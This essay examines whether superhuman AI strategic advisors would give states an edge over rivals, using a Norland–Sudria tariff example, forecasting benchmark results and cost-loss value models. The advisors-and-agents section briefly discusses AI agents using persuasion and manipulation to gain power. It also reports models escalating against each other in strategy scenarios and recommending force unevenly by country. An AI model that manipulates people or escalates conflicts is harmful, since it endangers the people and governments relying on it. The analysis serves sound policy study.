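# Strategic advantage for states that hold superhuman AI advisors over those that lack them

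## What a superhuman strategic advisor would be, and how advice becomes power

A superhuman strategic advisor is an AI that gives better forecasts, analysis and recommendations than the best human teams on matters of state such as diplomacy, trade and war. People still decide and act. The AI could advise them on whether to sign a treaty, what tariff to accept or where to station troops. Governments already employ large staffs to advise on such questions, including intelligence services, foreign ministries and military planners.

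An advisory asymmetry exists when one state has such an advisor and its rival has none, or has a clearly weaker one. The better-advised state hopes to gain strategic advantage, the ability to get better outcomes than a rival in diplomacy, trade or war from given resources. The definition specifies given resources because an advisor adds no ships, money or territory and can only help a state make better use of what it has.

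"Superhuman" has a clear meaning in chess. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts the average serious player at a rating of 1,500, the best human at 2,837 and the best programs at about 3,700, but finds the term much less clear in most other activities. In statecraft, anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but a recommendation is much harder to grade because nobody sees what would have followed from the advice the government rejected. A claim that an AI is superhuman at strategy may therefore rest on measurement for its forecasts and on expert opinion for everything else.

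### Facts, forecasts, analysis and recommendations

The word "advice" covers four different products, and an invented trade negotiation shows how they differ. Norland and Sudria are negotiating over Sudria's 20 per cent tariff on Norland's machine tools. Each percentage point off the tariff is worth $100 million a year to Norland. Norland's trade officials believe that Sudria will cut the tariff to 12 per cent but no lower. Only Norland has a superhuman strategic advisor.

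The advisor might supply a fact about the rival, such as that two of Sudria's largest carmakers have put off new plants because the tariff makes the tools too expensive. It might forecast an 85 per cent chance that Sudria's government will call an election for October and want a deal to show voters before then. It might analyse options, setting out what Norland can expect from signing at 12 per cent now, from waiting until September, and from offering a larger import quota for Sudrian grain. Or it might recommend that Norland wait until September, offer the quota, and settle for 6 per cent.

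Each of these is judged by a different standard. A fact is true or false, and a rival can hide it. A forecast is a probability, so it takes a long run of forecasts to judge a forecaster. An analysis is only as good as its model of how the other side will react. A recommendation needs sound facts, forecasts and analysis, as well as an understanding of what the government wants. Evidence about one product therefore applies only in part to the others. For example, wartime codebreakers mostly delivered facts, and forecasting tournaments test forecasts but not recommendations.

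An early prototype produced more than one of these in a single exchange. In War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, William Barry and Blair Wilcox describe an "artificial-intelligence-enabled strategic advisor" that took part in a wargame with twenty-three two-star generals. The scenario was a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One participant asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would need to drive from a port to its objective with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The system answered about six hours and recommended ways to ease the movement, and a Marine Corps officer then proposed a change to the plan. The exchange illustrates how advice can alter a decision, but the advice was hardly superhuman, since a staff officer with a calculator could have done the sum. Barry developed the system himself, and he and Wilcox report no comparison with a group that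 worked without it.

### Advisors and agents

An advisor leaves the acting to people, whereas much of the writing on AI and power concerns systems that act. A system of that kind that is superhuman at strategy is called a "strategically superhuman agent". The term comes from *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which a user named benwr posted on the forum LessWrong no later than February 2025. Benwr appears to be Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, whom the AI safety organisation Palisade Research lists as a senior researcher and as acting director of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future course of AI. The post carries no AI Impacts label.

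Benwr wanted to say at what point humanity would have lost the game to AI, and found the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence, too vague about which abilities matter. An AI that is hopeless at physically solving a Rubik's Cube could still be dangerous, since it could pay or persuade a person to solve one. What counts, in benwr's view, is real-world strategic action, and an agent is strategically superhuman when it is better at this than the best groups of humans. The post names three sets of skills that such action requires at present:

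- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups;
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and acquiring resources on a scale of years, and adjusting the plans as situations change.

In the comments, a reader objected that a clever agent on a laptop with little money would not achieve much. Benwr replied that such an agent would not qualify, because the definition covers the resources for action as well as the reasoning behind it. An advisor need not meet this definition. It may predict and plan better than any human team and still have no budget, envoys or authority, which the state has to provide.

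In another exchange under the post, a commenter pointed out that AI systems may strengthen the human groups who use them, which raises the standard an agent must meet to count as superhuman. benwr accepted that the standard would change. The same applies to rivalry between states. Norland's advisor competes with Sudria's officials and whatever AI Sudria has given them, so a lead over unaided humans may be worth little if every serious rival also uses AI.

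An AI that is only meant to advise can in practice end up making the decisions. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, suspects that leaders may be too arrogant, and too uncertain of the results, ever to hand over strategic decisions completely. But he also points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with tiring and uncertain questions outsource their judgement to a model. He also worries that if AI systems on both sides trade dozens of moves a day, leaders may be afraid to step in. When he had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to one another's moves in strategy scenarios, even models aware of the risk of escalation fell into spirals of move and countermove. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since he ran few scenarios with few models. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical about nuclear weapons. It distinguishes a leader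 who consults an AI about a strike from one who has already handed the decision to a machine, and considers both politically very unlikely. It is easier to imagine a president gradually ceding less consequential decisions by approving every recommendation unread, which in effect lets the AI act on its own.

### Routes to power that do not run through advice

Strategic advantage comes in degrees. The greatest is decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The *Decisive strategic advantage* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that what is sufficient depends on circumstances, since a technology that would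 have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a definition that covers "all levers of power" and requires the leader to sustain its position indefinitely. They think it far from clear that AI could bring this about, because the leading state would also have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to something short of disaster. A better tariff gives Norland a strategic advantage but not a decisive one, because it does nothing to disarm Sudria.

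People who do expect AI to confer decisive advantage mostly expect it to come from automated research and military technology rather than from advice. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, surveyed expert statements and named one view the "dominance doctrine": that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The doctrine relies on AI that carries out AI research, so that a small lead compounds, and on AI that develops and operates military technology, such as drone swarms, cyberweapons, and defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise expects that a national project would, by default, automate the development of AI and then of other technologies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe states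 using AI to strengthen their economies and militaries, and rivals sabotaging any bid for sole dominance. None of these scenarios is driven by a very good advisor. The closest any of these sources comes is an open question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* about whether a state could gain decisive advantage through propaganda and persuasion alone.

*AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, separates the routes more clearly. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wanted to identify the technical uncertainties that AI developers could help resolve for national security planners. They reviewed earlier studies and interviewed senior figures, and their acknowledgements name eighteen, including the former US national security advisor H. R. McMaster. They declined to predict timelines and instead set out open questions along three pathways: deterrence and the projection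 of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its competitive environment.

Some routes to power depend little on advice. In one of their examples, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing technology tenfold by 2030. By 2040 navies would have about a century's worth of advances, and submarines that carry nuclear missiles might no longer be able to hide. An advisor could warn a government of this or recommend a response, but the shift in power would come from the sensors.

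Pruet and colleagues list as unresolved what will enable AI to exceed humans at devising strategy, courses of action and negotiation tactics. They say the stakes include better diplomacy and the possibility of decisive advantage, but they examine three other questions in detail, on the acceleration of science, inequality in computing power, and the survival of secrets. So in February 2026 a leading AI company with good access to the national security world still treated superhuman strategy as an open question, even though the same paper rated AI forecasts of world events as about as accurate as those of experts.

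Their pages on secrecy do concern an advisor's work. They use "social secrets" to mean facts about the human world, such as what a cabinet said while discussing war plans. A model that predicts behaviour very well might come close to reconstructing that conversation without a spy or a leak, and its forecast about a rival would then differ little from a fact.

Advice is also easier to separate from the other routes in theory than it would be in the historical record. Pruet and colleagues observe that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together, so the group that first crosses one threshold may also be the first to cross many others. The state with the best advisor would then probably have the best research AI as well, and if it prospered, historians would struggle to tell which had caused its success.

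### The chain from advice to power

Advice turns into power only if five things happen. The advice must be better than what the government would otherwise have had. It must change a decision. People must carry the decision out. The result must still be a gain after the opponent has responded. And the gain must arrive before the rival has caught up. In Norland's case, the potential gain is the difference between a 12 per cent tariff and a 6 per cent one, or $600 million a year, and a failure at any step can eliminate it.

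The advantage depends first on the quality of the advice. If the advisor is wrong, and Sudria would rather have no deal than go below 12 per cent, then Norland holds out for 6, the talks collapse, and Norland forgoes the $800 million a year that its officials' cautious plan would have brought. If the advisor is right but the officials had already arrived at 6 per cent themselves, the advice gains Norland nothing.

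Advice can be both right and new and still be ignored. Norland's minister might sign at 12 per cent anyway because he or she has promised exporters a deal by June. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, a February 2025 post about AI that does strategic analysis, argues that when leaders decide badly on major questions, the cause is more often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness than a lack of intelligence, and that somebody was often already recommending the right move. The post gives no data for this, but its writer builds decision-analysis tools and so has an interest in believing the opposite.

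If the minister does wait, Norland's parliament still has to approve the grain quota and its customs service has to issue the licences. The farm ministry stalls, and Sudria sees no reason to sign. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* offers the guess that a 20 per cent improvement in an organisation's big-picture strategy might add only 0.5 per cent to its profits, because so much depends on executing details well and on advantages such as a monopoly.

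Sudria can respond, too. Its government notices that Norland is playing for time, guesses why, and passes a law against any tariff below 12 per cent. The advisor was right about what Sudria would have accepted in the spring, but that knowledge is now useless. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, points out that limits on a negotiator's authority can help, since nobody can extract a concession from a party with no power to make it. More capability is therefore not always an advantage in a negotiation. Pruet and colleagues describe a mechanism that favours the better advisor. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Once one side can reliably see that far ahead and the other cannot, it can set traps the other cannot avoid. The gains from better planning could then come in jumps, with little benefit until the planner sees past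 the depth of the typical trap.

The remaining factor is time. Suppose Sudria acquires a comparable advisor in August, while the talks are still open. The advisor reports that Norland's toolmakers have unsold stock and badly need a deal, so Sudria holds firm at 12 per cent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that advantage is always relative, so if AI improves gradually, other states can build their own and keep rough parity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems but not against rivals only slightly behind. Both papers discuss military dominance, but the reasoning applies at least as well to advice, since Norland's opportunity came from seeing something that Sudria did not know it could see.

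The chain limits the value of good advice. If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making the advice certain to be better, and changing nothing else, would raise that only to about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

In a real negotiation, Norland might succeed only in part, settling at 9 per cent and keeping half the prize. The conditions are also not independent, because a good enough advisor would allow for the minister's promise, the slow farm ministry and the likely Sudrian law, and would recommend something that Norland could carry out. Much of the disagreement over what such an advisor is worth is about how far better advice can make up for weaknesses at later stages. Better advice cannot supply customs officers, but it can sometimes help a state secure a deal before its rival has an advisor too. If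 Norland had signed a ten-year agreement at 6 per cent in September, Sudria would have had to wait for the renewal to benefit from an advisor that arrived in October.

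## How good AI forecasting and strategic judgement are now

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence about whether they can match the best people at recommending policies, partly because few researchers have tested this.

### How forecasts are scored

The most common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

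The company Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. According to its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), on the eve of the November 2026 election they gave Josh Turek, the Democrat in Iowa's US Senate race, a 52 per cent chance of winning, while prices on the betting site Polymarket implied 43 per cent. Turek won, so the superforecasters' Brier score on that race, where lower is better, was (1 − 0.52)² ≈ 0.23, and Polymarket's was (1 − 0.43)² ≈ 0.32. Over all 16 races that Good Judgment scored, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call.

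The forecasting site Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first forecaster's probability for the actual outcome to the second's. A positive score means the first forecaster did better, zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the second did better. In Iowa, the superforecasters would have scored 100 × ln(0.52/0.43) ≈ 19 against Polymarket.

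### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots, since 2024, in a series now named FutureEval. In the January to April 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, then combined them into one team and the professionals into another, using each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions.

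*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for all six seasons. The third column below converts each score to its equivalent on a single yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 70 per cent chance.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | Bots' equivalent forecast | Significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% | Yes |
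| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals for the first year, then closed most of the gap within about nine months. The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time (p = 0.935). This does not prove that the teams are equal. Metaculus gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

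The best individual people are still ahead. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bot also matters a great deal. A team made up of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the top ten did in 2024. The leading entries do more than a plain chatbot. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several searches of news and other sources in parallel, puts the question to AI models, and combines the answers from repeated runs. A government that typed its questions into a commercial model would therefore probably get somewhat worse forecasts than the leading bots produce.

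AI systems also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. In August, while the summer Cup was still under way, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thought they were close. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but he called such tournaments more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head tests. By November, Alexander (2026) was citing the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions.

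### ForecastBench and the market-price objection

ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters. Its best-known result appeared in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system came from a company called Cassi AI.

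Half the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. FRI considers these "market questions" in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too.

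FRI warns that its comparison of superforecasters with newer AI systems depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two groups have answered different questions. It also warns that the confidence intervals overlap heavily, which fits parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from later that month, went further, pointing out that the superforecasters in the 2024 sample had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. They normally forecast and update in teams, and earlier trials had found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is fair, because it is easier for an AI to match individuals who forecast once than a team that argues and revises for weeks. The team is also the better comparison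 for an intelligence service.

A more technical objection is that forecasters are shown the market's own price on each market question, taken ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the 527 entries with enough resolved questions against that price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus reported that 442 had done significantly worse than the price and none had demonstrably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

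FRI also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On an index where perfect forecasts earn 100 and always answering 50 per cent earns 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Dominus's headline slightly overstates the case. The significance test compares each forecast with the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown and somewhat more accurate (average Brier score 0.077 rather than 0.084). Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw. In a simpler count against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than they would have by copying it.

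FRI seems to accept the arithmetic. When Dominus asked about the scoring rule, FRI confirmed the reasoning behind it, and it had already disclosed in earlier papers how much the price helps. The objection does not overturn the parity finding, because the superforecasters saw the price too. FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would settle the complaint about the old baseline, but it appears not to have published results by early December.

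The objection matters more for statecraft than for the leaderboard, because Norland's advisor would have to forecast things that no market prices, such as the lowest tariff that Sudria's cabinet would accept. The Metaculus tournament is better evidence of the ability to forecast without a market price, because the bots could not see the professionals' answers, although they could search the web for prices on similar questions. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market, but its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

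### What the scores leave out

Forecasting tournaments have to use questions that resolve soon enough to award prizes, so they don't test forecasts over the decades that a trade treaty or a warship programme lasts. All the questions in Metaculus's spring round, for example, resolved by May 2026. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave 7 per cent, a rival system 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check before 2040.

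Human and AI forecasters can make the same errors when the world is changing quickly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and it did. Alexander describes AI progress as an anomaly that forecasters have underestimated every year, though some experts he spoke to disputed that there was a problem. If forecasters also underestimate other sudden breaks with the past, AI that matches superforecasters would be least useful to a government when it most needed warning.

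Good average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in particular subjects. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The analysis covered crowds, but an AI that relies on crowd prices could inherit their biases.

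Public forecasting tournaments cannot include secret questions or secret evidence. An AI advisor that could read intercepted cables might forecast a rival's moves far better than any bot on Metaculus. It might also do worse, because rival governments plant false signals, a problem that bots don't face when forecasting something like Tesla's delivery figures. Some agencies may have tested this in secret.

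Forecasting tournaments also provide the questions, so their scores don't measure how well a system can come up with its own. Much of an intelligence analyst's work is noticing that a question exists. No list of forecasting questions in December 2010 would have included the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire that month and helped start the Arab Spring. A system that can produce its own questions might help with this part of the work.

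The most important omission is the choice between policies. Forecasters in a tournament might predict whether Sudria's tariff will be below 8 per cent in December, but Norland's minister needs to know how that forecast would change if Norland signed now, waited, or offered the grain quota. Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI systems on conditional forecasts like these in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted a year later still thought AI was worse at this than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. FRI expects to have a proper measure within months.

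Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose Norland tends to wait when it sees signs that Sudria is under pressure. Waiting will then be correlated with low tariffs, even if it has no effect on them. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares two futures that differ only in Norland's decision, although only one of them can be observed.

FRI gets round this by using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to see what the rejected policy would have led to. It is uncertain whether skill at predicting these outcomes carries over from a game to a real cabinet, but the method at least shows how much worse a system is at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

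Testing language models on real past crises is harder, because their training data usually includes how the crises ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) treats this leakage as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting, and cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know the outcome does not reliably make it reason as if it didn't know.

### Tests of foreign-policy judgement and warning

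Very few researchers have tested AI on statecraft directly. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records of research on AI and its governance and found 12 papers that did so. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, and the other seven used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. The screening relied on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some papers, but a few more would still leave the total very small.

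They attribute the shortage to the subject itself. Governments pursue security, money, legitimacy and re-election at the same time, so test writers must first decide what counts as success, which is partly a political choice. Foreign ministries are also least willing to release the records that would make the best test material.

The largest of the direct tests, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem by not marking answers right or wrong. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI put 66,473 questions to seven models. They generated the questions by swapping different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a state rejects an old border treaty and must choose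 between accepting the existing border and sending troops to occupy the disputed area.

Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The advice also varied by country. When the only options were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while none did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when the team kept only scenarios that all five countries shared. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* covers eight models and reports a similar bias, with more escalatory advice for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia.

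All these models date from around 2024, and current ones may behave differently. The benchmark shows that two capable models given the same facts can recommend opposite courses of action because they were trained differently. It cannot show which recommendation was better. Jensen and colleagues did not test human diplomats on the scenarios, so nobody knows whether a foreign ministry would have been more consistent.

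Strategic warning, the early notice of wars, coups and other shocks, ought to be easier to assess because events eventually confirm or refute it. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The study was done for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and drew on a literature review and interviews with officials, academics and companies. It also mentioned reported successes, including a company's predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a US military system that forecast Taliban attacks.

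Their conclusion predates the jump in forecasting skill, since in the spring of 2025 the Metaculus bots were still about 20 points behind the professionals. The two obstacles they identified may remain despite that jump. Wars and coups are rare and records of them are incomplete, so a model has few examples to learn from. Many also depend on one leader's decision, which even excellent secret intelligence may not reveal.

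Rare events are hard to predict, and forecasts of them are hard to score. Suppose a war breaks out in one month out of a hundred. A forecaster who says 1 per cent every month has a Brier score of 0.0099. Another says 50 per cent in four months, including the month the war starts, and 1 per cent in the rest, and scores 0.0101. The second forecaster gave one real warning and three false alarms, yet scores slightly worse than the first, who never warned. Most governments would accept the false alarms to get the warning, so ranking advisors by average score could lead them to choose the wrong one.

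### From parity to superhuman advice

The evidence suggests that AI matches the best human forecasters on short-range public questions, but doesn't yet show that it beats them. AI is already much faster and cheaper. Alexander's AI forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, while he estimates that a team of superforecasters would take several weeks and cost thousands of dollars. De Neufville estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

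That advantage could matter even if accuracy never rose above the human level. Norland's trade ministry could hire a team of superforecasters for perhaps three questions before the talks. With an AI, it could ask about every plausible tariff, quota and signing date, and ask again each morning. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. Forecasting hundreds of branches comes closer to meeting that need, provided that the conditional forecasts are any good, and AI still seems to trail the best people on those.

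A recommendation also requires someone to decide which outcomes matter most, and no forecasting score measures how well an AI understands a government's aims. Pozniak and Sania suggest starting by breaking a foreign ministry's work into limited tasks, such as mapping each party's constraints or drafting a set of options, and comparing officials working alone, a model working alone and the two together. If officials with the model reliably did better than the best officials without it, on tasks covering most of a ministry's work, there would be good grounds for calling the advice superhuman. Nobody has published such a result, so for now the claim that any AI is a superhuman strategic advisor is extrapolated from performance on forecasting questions about car deliveries and interest rates.

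## What better forecasts are worth to a government

A more accurate forecast helps a government only if it leads to a better decision. The value of information measures this benefit as how much better a decision-maker expects to do with a piece of information than without it. Unlike a Brier score, this value depends on what is at stake and what the government can do about it.

### The cost-loss model

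The simplest way to calculate the value of a forecast is the "cost-loss model" from meteorology. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to the early twentieth century, and researchers still use it to judge new forecasting systems. *GenCast* (2023) applied it to an AI weather model, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applied it to six-hour forecasts of extreme rain.

In the model, a decision-maker faces a possible event that would cause a loss, L. The decision-maker can prevent the loss by paying C for protection, but must do so before knowing whether the event will happen. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L.

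Suppose Norland imports most of its fuel through a narrow strait, and a nearby civil war might close it next year. A closure would cost Norland $100 billion. Spending $10 billion now on chartered tankers and extra storage would prevent the whole loss, so Norland should spend the money if the chance of a closure is above 10 per cent. Norland estimates the chance at 8 per cent from past experience, so it does nothing, and its expected cost is $8 billion.

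Now give Norland a forecaster who either issues a warning for the coming year or stays silent. The hit rate, H, is the share of closures that the forecaster warns of. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of years without a closure in which the forecaster warns anyway. If Norland buys protection after every warning, its expected cost is:

C × [pH + (1 − p)F] + L × p(1 − H)

The first part is spending on protection, and the second is the loss from closures that came without a warning. With 80 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms, the sum is 10 × (0.064 + 0.092) + 100 × 0.016, or $3.16 billion. The table gives the same calculation for other forecasters, in billions of dollars.

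| Forecaster | Protection before real closures | Protection after false alarms | Losses from missed closures | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.60 | 3.16 |
| 90% hits, 5% false alarms | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The 80 per cent forecaster saves Norland $4.84 billion. The 90 per cent forecaster makes half as many errors of each kind but saves only another $1.18 billion. Halving the errors again would save $0.59 billion more. Each halving saves less than the one before because even a perfect forecaster cannot bring the cost below $0.8 billion, the price of protection in the years when Norland needs it.

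A state's advantage over a rival with a weaker advisor is therefore smaller than the full value of its own advisor. If Sudria faces the same risk and has the 80 per cent forecaster while Norland has the 90 per cent one, Norland's advantage is $1.18 billion. It would be $6.02 billion, the amount Norland saves compared with having no forecaster, only if Sudria had no forecaster.

### When a better forecast changes nothing

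A forecast that never changes what a government does is worth nothing, however accurate it is. A warning from the 80 per cent forecaster raises the probability of a closure from 8 to 41 per cent, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 1.9 per cent. Norland's threshold for buying protection is 10 per cent, so it buys protection after a warning and not otherwise. The same forecaster would be worthless if protection cost only $1 billion or as much as $50 billion, because Norland should then buy it every year at the lower price and never at the higher one, with or without a warning.

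Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson found that a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40 per cent of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Forecasts given as probabilities helped a much wider range of users, since each could act at a different threshold. Norland would likewise need a probability rather than a yes or no, since a 20 per cent chance of a closure would justify its $10 billion fuel plan but not a $30 billion naval operation to keep the strait open.

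Returns to accuracy do not always diminish. Suppose the chance of a closure is only 1 per cent, so that Norland's expected cost without a forecast is $1 billion. A warning from the 80 per cent forecaster raises the probability to 7.5 per cent, which is below the threshold. Norland should ignore it, because acting on these warnings would raise its expected cost to $1.27 billion. A warning from the 90 per cent forecaster raises the probability to 15 per cent, and acting on these warnings lowers Norland's expected cost by $315 million. All of that saving comes from the improvement in accuracy, since the 80 per cent forecaster is worth nothing to Norland in this case.

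A forecaster of rare disasters may need to be very good to be useful at all, so a superhuman one could be worth far more than a merely competent one. Mueller and Rauh point out in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* that rarity also makes forecasting harder.

The usual accuracy scores can hide these differences. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of someone who always gives the base rate, equals the average value of the forecast to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most real thresholds seem to be low. Richardson cites estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries. One set of five-day forecasts of heavy rain had a skill score of only 0.06, yet the users who gained most got about 60 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast.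 Governments may also have low thresholds, because precautions against war often cost much less than war. If so, the skill score may understate what a forecast is worth to them.

These calculations give the most that a forecast could be worth to someone who uses it well. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that its figure for road maintenance is the value at the best threshold tested, not what a road authority would get from a threshold chosen in advance. Setting a threshold is harder in statecraft because a cabinet must first agree on a value for the losses from a war, including the deaths. The model also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average costs. A state that might not survive a defeat would reasonably take precautions at a lower probability than C/L.

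### The return on preventing conflict

*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), applies similar reasoning to armed conflict. It estimates that a dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries already suffering high levels of violence.

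Their model begins with a machine-learning system that uses records of past violence and nearly six million newspaper articles to forecast each country's risk of conflict over the next year. A second statistical model uses these forecasts to place each country, for each month, in one of 12 stages from settled peace to intense violence. The team then counted how often countries moved from each stage to each of the others between January 2000 and April 2023.

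Peace and conflict both tend to persist. In a simplified model with four stages, a country at very low risk has a 97 per cent chance of still being at very low risk three months later. A country in the most violent stage almost never returns directly to safety. It first passes through a long period of high risk, during which fighting often resumes. Economists call this the conflict trap. Preventing a first outbreak is especially valuable because one war raises the chance of another.

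Mueller and colleagues next put a price on each stage, covering lost economic output, deaths, refugees and aid. They value a life at $900,000 and estimate that a year in the worst stage shrinks a country's economy by 9.2 per cent. Intervening costs at least $3 per person a year, and more in stages with more expected deaths. Each intervention makes a country somewhat less likely to move to a worse stage and somewhat more likely to move to a better one. Finally, they use dynamic programming to find the best policy at every stage, taking into account that a government that fails to prevent a war can still try to contain it later.

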